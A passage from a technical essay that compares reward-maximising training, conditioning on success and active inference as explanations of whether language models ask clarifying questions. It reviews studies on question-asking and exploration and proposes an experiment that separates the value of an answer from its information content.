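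A conversation breaks the first condition because the user writes some of the turns and tools return results. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the effect of an action on such an environment is usually unknown and may be random, and some actions are irreversible. Hidden intent can break the second condition even in a single reply, because whether the reply is right may depend on what the user meant.

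Whether the optimism returns then depends on how developers train. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. Their objective is

E[ reward of the whole run − η Σ D(model's turn ‖ base model's turn) ]

where η plays the part of β and the environment, not the model, supplies the tool results. The penalty covers only the model's own turns. This is Levine's correction with the base model as the prior over actions, so it contains no optimism. Training raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.5% to 83.9%. The experiment hardly tests the correction, though, because a code interpreter usually returns the same output for the same code.

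*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) draws runs directly from the posterior for models that outsiders can use but not retrain. Fifteen copies of the agent attempt the task in parallel. At chosen steps, a smaller trained model judges the copies, and the method drops unpromising ones and duplicates promising ones. On a set of simulated science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.25 with a single run, 0.62 with the best of 15 independent runs and 0.67 with this method. On a crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored lower with the method than with the best of 15, at 0.79 against 0.89.

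The paper's derivation includes the tools' behaviour in the prior, so the posterior is an ordinary conditional distribution over whole runs. The paper says that KL-regularised training aims at the same posterior. That is true if the tools are deterministic, but training can't change the odds of a random tool. Two features of the practical method limit the harm from this mismatch. First, the method fits the judging model to the rewards that followed each step, and the best fit to those is the average reward, not the average of the exponentiated reward. Second, the method ends by choosing among runs that have already happened, so any luck in the winning run is real. But this requires 15 attempts at the same task, and an assistant can't discard an attempt in which it sent a confidential report to the wrong Sam.

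#### One rating or the average

Ratings are another source of randomness. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, so a reply's score depends a good deal on who rates it.

Suppose every rater gives reply A a score of −1, while half of them give reply B a score of 0 and the other half −4. The base model writes each reply half the time, and β is 1. If developers average the ratings first, B's weight is exp(−2) and the tuned model writes it 27% of the time. If they instead weight each sampled reply by the exponential of the one rating it received, B's average weight is 0.51 and the model writes it 58% of the time. The tuned model then prefers the divisive reply because the scores of −4 add almost nothing to B's average weight.

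Yes/no ratings are safer because, with only two possible scores, the average exponential rises with the share of raters who say yes. Selecting on single ratings therefore can't put two replies in the wrong order. Russo uses this to build a safe version of the method for any reward. He scales the reward to lie between 0 and 1, draws one "success" label with that probability, and imitates the successes. This weights each action by its average reward, as Toussaint and Storkey's model did, and he proves that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the average reward. In the lottery, the safe action scales to 0.9 and the risky one to 0.5, so the agent takes the risk 36% of the time, compared with 58% under plain conditioning. The bad choices in the lottery therefore come more from the exponential than from conditioning on success.

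The safe version can be very slow. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the model starts by choosing them equally often, one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Developers often speed things up by keeping only runs above a high score, and Russo shows the risk with a choice among 100 options. One option averages 0.9 and its scores stay close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, with scores that tend towards the extremes. With a cut-off of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time and a typical alternative about 30%. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 reduces those rates to 1.5% and about 6%, so imitating the runs that pass makes the model worse.

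### Return-conditioned sequence models

Researchers have studied this failure most closely in models that resemble language models but play games and control robots. The best known is the Decision Transformer of 2021. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on logged episodes in which each step is labeled with the reward still to come. To use the trained model, one labels the current step with a high reward, and the model predicts the next action.

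Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data such a model learns

p(u | x, return g) = p(u | x) × p(g | x, u) / p(g | x)

This is plain conditioning, with the logged behaviour in place of the base model and "the return is g" in place of the optimality variable.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests the consequences on three tasks. The first is a gambling task with three actions, one of which always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In data from an agent that acts at random, this second action accounts for a third of the episodes that paid 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 should choose it a third of the time and average −0.17. The second task is the board game Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes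 leaves the rightmost column open, and the data includes a player who always uses that column. The third is a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Value-based method (CQL) | Conditioning on average returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

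The best possible average is 1 in every task. The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as at most 0.2. In 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with five million frames of data than with 5% of them, as expected if the objective is the problem.

The last column shows the correction that Paster and colleagues propose. They group the logged episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next, label each episode with its group's average return, and train on those labels. They prove that a model trained this way reliably reaches a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. This is Levine's constraint, applied to the training labels instead of the planner.

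A little randomness can be enough to make the model fall short of the return it aims for. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where ε is the chance of an unexpected outcome at each step, α is the share of logged episodes that reach the target, and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and ten steps, this bound is 12, but no episode can return more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.99 and another gives 1 with a probability of 1%, and a model that aims for 1 always picks the second.

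Another of their examples is weaker evidence against conditioning on success than it looks. In 1% of episodes, the logged agent picks an action that succeeds 99% of the time. In the rest, it picks one that succeeds 1% of the time. Conditioning on success gives each action a probability of one half, which is far from the best policy. But average reward rises from 0.02 to 0.50 in a single round, so the example shows the slow improvement Russo describes rather than a bet on luck. Their larger experiments all use deterministic tasks, where the method's problem was a shortage of high-return episodes.

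Later corrections mostly separate the agent's choices from the environment's randomness. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues found in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that modelling a car's actions and the traffic as one sequence leads to dangerously optimistic driving in simulation, so they trained separate models for the policy and the world. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) replaces the return with a learned label and penalises any information in the label about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action provide. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) handles games with random transitions by relabelling the logged episodes.

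A language model is in the same position whenever developers select whole conversations by how they turned out, for example by prompting it to continue a transcript with a top rating or fine-tuning it on the best-rated dialogues. Both methods select the user's turns as well as the model's. None of these studies tested a tuned language model, so they show what the method does in principle, but the size of the effect in dialogue could be quite different.

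### The same model as an expected free energy minimiser

To write the tuned model in active inference terms, we need something to stand for each part of the theory.

| Part of the theory | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Observations | The user's replies and the tools' results |
| Actions | The text of the model's own turns |
| Hidden states | What the user means, and facts the model lacks |
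| Beliefs | Implicit in the model's predictions, such as how the user would answer a question |
| Prior over plans | The base model |
| Preference prior | The exponential of r/β, normalised |
| Information gain | Nothing in the standard loss |

With these choices, the probability of a turn u is proportional to

π₀(u) exp( Q(u)/β + γ × information gain )

where Q(u) is the expected reward of the turn and everything after it, less the penalty for later departures from the base model. KL-regularised training gives γ = 0, and active inference requires γ = 1. This is Kouw's formula with the base model as the prior, but it scores a policy instead of a fixed plan.

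The KL penalty isn't a source of information gain, although both are divergences. The penalty compares the model's turns with the base model's turns. If we extend it to the whole conversation, the user's replies have the same probabilities on both sides and cancel, so the penalty doesn't depend on how much the model would learn from a reply. The pretraining loss isn't a source either. It measures how surprising a given text is, which corresponds to the free energy of an observation the agent already has, and the model doesn't choose the text.

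A developer could add the information-gain term by having the tuned model predict the user's possible answers to a question, then measuring how far each answer would shift the model's beliefs about what the user wants.

The existing loss can also be read as expected free energy, but only by relabelling its terms. If the reply is the observation and π\* is the preference prior, the risk is D(π ‖ π\*), which is exactly what KL-regularised training minimises. The information gain is then the entropy of the model's own reply, which measures uncertainty about what the model will write and is unrelated to the user.

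#### The case for the reading

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models are an unusual kind of active inference agent. Like other such agents, they have a generative model and improve it by reducing prediction error. They also act, because people publish their text, carry out their plans and connect them to other software. But in 2023 they lacked a fast way to perceive the results, which were fed back mainly through the training data of successor models, perhaps a year later. Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to shorten this delay. For agents that call tools, this has largely happened within a single task, because they read the result of each action before choosing the next, though their weights usually don't change.

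The psychologist Giovanni Pezzulo and co-workers object that living things learn their models through purposeful action, which gives them a sense that things matter, while generative AI learns from data that others collected. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear as the feedback loop between a model's actions and its training tightens. Training on tool use partly supports this reply, because the model learns from the results of its own actions.

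Korbak and colleagues also mention active inference favourably, as one of several frameworks that treat an agent as a generative model and so preserve the variety of its behaviour. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) lists three characteristics of an active inference agent: its beliefs and preferences are probability distributions, it acts on predictions, and it uses one inference process for both perception and action. A tuned language model arguably has at least the first.

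#### The case against

These similarities don't extend to expected free energy, the part of the theory in dispute, because Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on prediction error. An agent that chose its actions to reduce prediction error would avoid useful questions and ask ones it could already answer. The free energy of the future has the same problem.

The description in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* doesn't separate the theories either. It includes a summary from Millidge and co-workers in which the agent assumes that it reached its goals and infers what it probably did. This is conditioning on success, and Paster and colleagues describe the Decision Transformer in almost the same words.

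Kulveit and colleagues observe that during a conversation, a language model's own output becomes part of its input in the same form as everyone else's text. They compare this to a delusion in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. The observation counts in favour of plain conditioning. A planner that confused its own text with the user's would infer the user's replies along with its own, which is the source of the optimism bias. Chat models do receive markers that show who is speaking, so they need not confuse the two, and whether they do is a question about training and behaviour.

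### Ask or guess, with numbers

The earlier ask-or-guess problem shows how much the two objectives differ for a tuned model. The penalty is 4 for a wrong reply and 0.5 for a question, and we set β to 1. The base model asks 10% of the time and otherwise guesses between A and B. If it asks, it gives the right reply 95% of the time after the user answers.

Both objectives weight asking the same way. After the user has answered, the model controls whether its own answer is right, so the soft value applies and the weight is 0.95 + 0.05 × e⁻⁴, or 0.951. Multiplying this by e⁻⁰·⁵ for asking the question gives 0.577.

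Plain conditioning gives guessing the same weight as before, 0.509, while KL-regularised training averages the rewards before exponentiating and gives it a weight of e⁻², or 0.135. The information bonus for a fifty-fifty question is ln 2, which doubles the weight of asking.

| Objective | Weight of asking | Weight of guessing | Asks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10% | −1.87 |
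| Plain conditioning on the whole dialogue | 0.1 × 0.577 = 0.058 | 0.9 × 0.509 = 0.458 | 11% | −1.83 |
| KL-regularised training | 0.058 | 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.122 | 32% | −1.52 |
| The same, with an information bonus of ln 2 | 0.115 | 0.122 | 49% | −1.27 |

A model that always asked and then always gave the right reply would average −0.5. The bonus brings the model closer to that, but the KL penalty for moving further from the base model is larger than the gain. Under the training objective J, the model scores −1.78 with the bonus and −1.72 without it.

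A common training method would produce the 11%. Fan proves that KL-regularised training is equivalent to reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which developers sample replies from the base model and train on each one with a weight of exp(r/β). The proof holds for a single reply with a fixed reward. If developers apply the method to whole dialogues, each with a different user, lucky guesses keep their full weight and the model ends up asking 11% of the time. Training only on the model's own turns doesn't prevent this, because lucky dialogues still get larger weights. If developers keep only the top-scoring dialogues, the result is worse still, because any dialogue with a question scores at most −0.5 and the model learns never to ask.

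Lowering β makes the difference clearer. The bonus in this table keeps a weight of 1 relative to r/β, as in expected free energy.

| β | Plain conditioning | KL-regularised training | With the information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 32% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 68% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 98% | 99% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong reply from 4 to 40 has a similar effect. The model then asks almost every time under KL-regularised training, but still only 11% of the time under plain conditioning.

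The last two columns are much harder to tell apart. The bonus doubles the odds of asking, but so would raising the base model's rate of asking from 10% to 18%, or adding 0.69 to the reward for a question at β = 1. A tuned model's 49% rate of asking might therefore come from a bonus for information itself, from training text in which people ask more questions, or from raters who like being asked.

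## Checking whether language models seek information, and why

Most studies of question-asking in language models tell the model to ask questions and measure how good those questions are. Fewer measure whether models ask unprompted, and very few vary the conditions in a way that could show why they do or don't.

### Asking well when told to ask

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, built a version of Twenty Questions in which uncertainty can be measured exactly. A model has to identify a hidden item in a table, and on each turn it asks about one attribute, such as whether a place is coastal. A script looks up the answer and removes every item that doesn't match. With n items left, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits. A sample game with 25 places starts at 4.64 bits, and learning that the place is not coastal leaves nine places, or 3.17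 bits.

Seven models played the game: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some tables held 25 or 100 animals, cars or places with yes/no attributes. Others held 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects with eight attributes, such as colour and shape, each with up to five values. Dutta and colleagues compared the models with an optimal questioner, which works backwards from the end of the game to find the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average.

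The models reduced their uncertainty as they asked questions, but they asked more than the optimal strategy needs. The paper plots the gaps without giving numbers, but the rules limit how large the gaps can be. One answer carries at most 2.32 bits, so identifying one of 300 objects takes at least 3.5 questions on average. Asking about all eight attributes always identifies the object, so a model that never repeats a question needs at most about 4.5 more questions than the optimal strategy.

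This test measures how well the models choose questions more than why they ask them. The models were told to keep asking until one item remained, and no question carried a penalty. Even an agent that minimised expected free energy perfectly might not match the optimal questioner. If it has no preference among the answers and looks only one step ahead, it picks the attribute with the largest immediate information gain, which can take more questions overall. The models also had no tools or scratchpad, so they may have asked some of the extra questions because they lost track of which items were left.

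### What an outside calculation adds

Developers can improve the questions a model asks by calculating each question's information gain outside the model. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) did this for Twenty Questions with no fixed list of items or attributes. On each turn, the program does the following:

1. Prompt the model for a varied list of things the hidden item could be.
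2. Discard any that contradict the answers so far.
3. Prompt the model for candidate questions.
4. Calculate each question's expected information gain from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.
5. Ask the question with the highest gain.

The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-4o won, with 100 hidden items in each category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
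|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model reasons first, then writes it | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Model picks from the program's candidate questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Program picks, without discarding contradictory guesses | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Program picks, full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Across six models, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. The third row is the most informative about the models themselves, because GPT-4o was given the same candidate questions as the program and asked to choose the most informative one, yet it still did much worse. The fourth row shows that its guesses often contradicted answers it had already received. Both are failures of ability that would hold back a model whatever its objective.

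Choudhury and colleagues also tested a version that picks the question with the least predictable answer. It is hard to predict whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal, but knowing who the celebrity is barely helps, so the answer reveals almost nothing about their identity. With GPT-4o, the version won 64% of the celebrity games, compared with 86% for the full method. This version ignores ambiguity, which is also why the free energy of the expected future favoured the person who answers at random.

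Other researchers report similar gains. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, found that choosing questions by their information gain resolved ambiguous requests more effectively than relying only on the model's reasoning about the questions. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) tests models on a cooperative version of Battleship in which they can either ask a partner a question or fire a shot. Plain models did worse than 42 human players at asking informative questions and choosing good shots. Adding an outside calculation raised the small model Llama 4 Scout's win rate against humans from 8% to 82%, according to *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”*, an article from MIT EECS, where the researchers did the work. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a layer that weighs information gain against the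 cost of each source and also works with models that outsiders can't retrain.

If plain models already minimised expected free energy competently, these additions would help little. The large gains are evidence against that description, at least for the models tested, but the models could still have a drive for information that they are bad at acting on. The combined system follows an information objective because its developers wrote one into the program, so its success provides little evidence about the objective of the tuned model inside it.

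Information gain is also an unusually good objective in these games, because the whole task is to find out the answer. Dutta and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent finishes by stating a probability for every possibility, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, then the value of a question is exactly its information gain. Under other scoring rules, the two can differ.

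Their study of product descriptions shows the difference. The user has a hidden preference for tone, length and format, with two equally probable options for each. GPT-4o writes a description, and a program checks the length, the format and three required phrases. Without questions, 1 of 24 descriptions passed. With the best questioning rule, 9 of 24 passed, using about twice as many tokens.

A rule outside GPT-4o chose those questions. It ranked fixed questions by uncertainty per token, after multiplying the uncertainty by 1 for format, 0.6 for length and 0.25 for tone. The checker ignores tone, so the answer about tone is worthless, although it contains as much information as the answer about format. The rule worked well because Dutta and colleagues set these weights by hand to reflect the value of the answers.

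### Asking without being told

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models, two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 and one of GLM-5.3, on 48 practical tasks such as setting directory permissions. Each task had one version with full instructions and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses, the software that supplies its context and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

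When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. So in the second case, agents usually finished the task but broke a rule that the instructions had left vague or omitted.

To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they left undone but prevented few of the rule violations. Since the same agents mostly followed the rules when they knew them, this implies that they seldom asked questions in the runs where they went on to break one. Neither objective would have helped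 here, because both value a question according to the agent's own uncertainty, and an agent that has never considered a restriction has no uncertainty about it.

How often models asked questions also varied more between harnesses than between models. The observed rate therefore depends on both the model and its harness, so testing a model in a single setup could easily give the wrong idea of what it learned in training.

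Models can also ask too many questions. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), models questioned simulated clients before writing software. When the client was vague, the models tended to continue for more rounds, although their questions remained largely unproductive. An agent that learned how little this client's answers revealed would have stopped, whether it valued information for its own sake or for the better software it might lead to. This persistence looks more like a habit, though the models may have failed to notice that the client was unhelpful.

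In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score this trade-off directly. A dialogue earns 1 point if the assistant identifies what the user meant, and loses points for the tokens the assistant uses and for useless questions. They compare this total with that of a planner that knows the list of possible meanings. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they identified the user's meaning and when they stopped asking questions.

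Bandit tasks measure information seeking without requiring the model to ask questions. The model chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, and each choice gives it information about the option it picked. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models could use what they had learned to pick good options in small problems, but did worse as the problems grew to a moderate size. Reasoning models outperformed the others. Success in easy bandits is weak evidence of deliberate exploration, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) warns against concluding from it that a model would explore reliably in harder ones.

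### How training changes the number of questions

Preference tuning can make models ask fewer questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured grounding acts, which are things speakers do to check that they understand each other, such as asking follow-up questions. After one common form of preference tuning, the rate of these acts fell by an average of 7.0%, and a measure of the models' agreement with people on when to use them fell by 39.0%. The paper found no such effect from training on example replies alone. The models are old, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the figures.

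*STaR-GATE* (2024) attributes language models' failure to ask clarifying questions to rating one reply at a time. A rater who compares a question with a direct answer never sees the better answer that the question would have led to, so the question is penalised for the delay and gets no credit for the improvement. A perfect reward maximiser trained this way would learn not to ask, unless raters happened to like questions.

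*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a training method that simulates the user's answer to a clarifying question and the model's next reply, then labels the question by how good that reply is. Training on these labels gave better results than training on labels for single replies, and it can also teach a model when not to ask. The label is in effect a rough estimate of the value of information.

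Developers of search agents have used both kinds of objective. *From Search to Decision*, a survey by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes three methods. Search-R1 rewards only a correct final answer. CoBRA compares the reward with and without a search, which estimates the value of the information. StepSearch adds a reward for the information gained at each step, so its training objective includes an information term.

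One small experiment suggests that the extra term may be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a search agent rewarded only for correct answers with one that also earned a bonus for retrieving documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. The agent without the bonus improved more. But a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps, and finding documents that other attempts missed isn't the same as reducing the agent's own uncertainty.

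### Three reasons for asking

A preference-tuned model might ask a question because people ask questions in similar text, because asking tends to lead to a better-rated answer, or because training gave it a drive to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. Each explanation predicts different behavior when one feature of the situation changes and the rest stays fixed.

| What changes | Imitation | Reward for the better answer | Drive to reduce uncertainty |
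|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake becomes ten times as harmful | Asks slightly more, as people do | Gives up as much as ten times more to ask | The drive itself doesn't change |
| The question becomes more of a burden | Asks less if people would | Stops when the burden exceeds the value of the answer | Stops when the burden exceeds a fixed amount per unit of information |
| The missing fact no longer affects the outcome | Continues if people would | Stops | Continues |
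| More possibilities, none of which affect the outcome | Depends on the wording | Still doesn't ask | Asks more |

The imitation column is hard to fill in, because people also respond to stakes and relevance. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much. In one experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the customer's taste was unclear and the list was long, but unclear taste made no clear difference when the list was short, since they could just name every drink.

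In a second experiment, with about 120 people, a friend gave an instruction such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points compared with none, and more uncertainty made no further difference. Making a mistake more harmful, for example by having the person break down a door with a sledgehammer that could be the wrong one, added only about 4.5 points.

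A model that imitates people should respond to stakes, but weakly. It should also distinguish sharply between some uncertainty and none, but barely between two possibilities and three. The size of a model's response to stakes is more informative than its presence, which doesn't by itself show that the model is reasoning about reward.

### An experiment with the two Sams

The test can use the assistant with two Sams in its address book. In every version, the assistant can send the report at once or ask which Sam the user means, and the user always answers correctly. The experimenter separately varies the value of the answer and the amount of information in it. The table gives the highest penalty for a question at which each kind of agent, acting without randomness, would still ask.

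| Version | Reward maximiser | Expected free energy, fixed plans | Expected free energy, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure it is Lee, a mistake costs 3 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| 70% sure it is Lee, a mistake costs 30 | 9.00 | 0.61 | 9.61 |
| 70% sure it is Lee, but both Sams share an inbox | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Eight equally probable Sams who share an inbox | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 99% sure it is Lee, a mistake costs 90 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

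The shared inbox is the important change because the report arrives in the same place whichever Sam the user meant. The assistant still doesn't know which Sam that is, and the user's answer would be just as informative. In the last row, the answer is as valuable as in the first but provides less than a tenth of the information.

A real model chooses partly at random and has a base rate of asking, so the experimenter would fit rates of asking instead of looking for sharp limits. In the formula for a tuned model, the log odds of asking equal a constant for habit, plus the net reward from asking divided by β, plus γ times the information gain. Testing each version with several penalties gives enough data to estimate the constant, β and γ. The estimate of γ depends mostly on comparing versions with the same value but different amounts of information.

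Suppose a model asks 10% of the time when two Sams share an inbox. If γ is 1, increasing the number of Sams to eight multiplies the odds of asking by about 4.3, so the model would ask 33% of the time. If γ is 0, the rate would stay at 10%. A hundred runs of each version of the prompt would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.

Several precautions matter more than the number of runs.

1. Check the model's actual beliefs. Making it guess many times without the option to ask shows whether it really favours Lee 70% of the time. The contradictory guesses in *BED-LLM* are a good reason not to assume this.
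2. Run the same versions on the base model and on people. Eight Sams may simply look more confusing than two, and both comparisons would show how much of the increase comes from that.
3. Count stated assumptions separately. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts replies into those that ask, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no awareness of a gap. A model that writes "I assumed you meant Sam Lee" has noticed the uncertainty and has handled it without a question.
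4. Repeat everything in more than one harness, because of what *AM-Bench* found.
5. Test the test. Starting from one base model, train one copy on transcripts of people who ask, another on final outcomes only, and a third on outcomes plus an information bonus. If the method can't identify which copy is which, its verdict on an unknown model isn't worth much.

How the experimenter communicates the stakes can also distort the results. If the prompt says that a mistake loses 30 points and a question loses 1, any model that can follow instructions and do arithmetic will look like a reward maximiser. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) cites work by Berant and colleagues that trained models to adjust how often they ask for clarification according to a penalty given as input. Following such a number is useful, but it isn't evidence of what the model does by default. The stakes should therefore also come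 from the situation, such as a lunch menu in one version and a list of salaries in another. The researcher then needs the reward model from training, or fresh human ratings, to measure how bad a mistake is in each case.

Defenders of active inference could object to the shared inbox experiment on the grounds that a well-designed agent would leave the difference between the two Sams out of its model once it stopped mattering, and so would see no information to gain. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the general problem the "curse of curiosity". An agent that gathers all the information it can may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts, so it needs some way of selecting what is worth learning. But if it selects facts by their effect on reward, it no longer seeks information for its own sake, and its behaviour in this experiment would match the reward maximiser's, so active inference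 would lose the prediction that distinguished it.

### How close existing studies come

The closest study of language models is *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). Its program, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much each answer would improve the final reply. It asks a question only if the estimated improvement exceeds the burden on the user of reading and answering it. A second version, REIGN, uses information gain instead of improvement and is otherwise the same.

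On ambiguous factual questions, REIGN's answers were slightly more correct than REVOIR's when the assistant's first answer was final. But with GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN needed between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR, as did a simpler method that asks until its uncertainty falls below a threshold. When an answer's information content doesn't match its value, a program that seeks information asks questions that barely improve the reply.

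Nguyen-Hien and colleagues then let the simulated user correct a wrong reply, which makes a clarifying question less valuable. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections. Every other method, including plain prompting, asked more questions. If the plain model asked questions to improve its final reply, it should have asked fewer once the user could correct it. This is evidence against the reward explanation for that model, provided the model understood that corrections were possible.

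Plain reasoning models mostly failed in the other direction, by asking too few questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few above low reasoning effort, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. If these models had a strong drive to reduce uncertainty, they should have asked more, since they had the opportunity and the computing time to do so.

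In one household task, imitation taught a model to ask questions but not to judge when an answer was worth getting. The task was to prepare meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions that would make it act more like a fully informed teacher satisfied 44% of the preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% with about a fifth as many questions.

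*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes another existing test, the Horizon Task, which has the same structure as the shared inbox. A person makes four fixed plays on two slot machines, which may show one machine three times and the other once, and then gets either one free choice or six. With one choice left, information about the less familiar machine has no later use. A reward maximiser should therefore try that machine more often when six choices remain, while an agent with a fixed information bonus should favour it in both cases.

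*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave the task to GPT-3 in text form and found no sign that it deliberately chose the less familiar machine. *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a set of psychological tests for language models. GPT-3 is far behind current models, but the task could easily be repeated with them. However, the agent learns by choosing a machine, so the task measures exploration and not the willingness to interrupt a user. Published versions of the task are also probably in the models' training data.

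Some studies vary one of the other features. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) changes how much a search costs and how often a human is available to answer, but a policy outside the model decides when to ask. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) examines what models prefer to find out when no decision depends on the answer, which is when a drive for information should be easiest to see.

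None of these studies lets the model decide whether to ask while varying the value of the answer separately from its information content. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come nearest, but letting the user correct mistakes makes the question less valuable and also makes guessing more informative, because the user's reaction reveals whether the guess was right. An agent with either objective would then have a reason to ask less. Sending both Sams' mail to one inbox avoids this, as long as the user doesn't comment on the result, because it removes the value of the answer without teaching the assistant anything.
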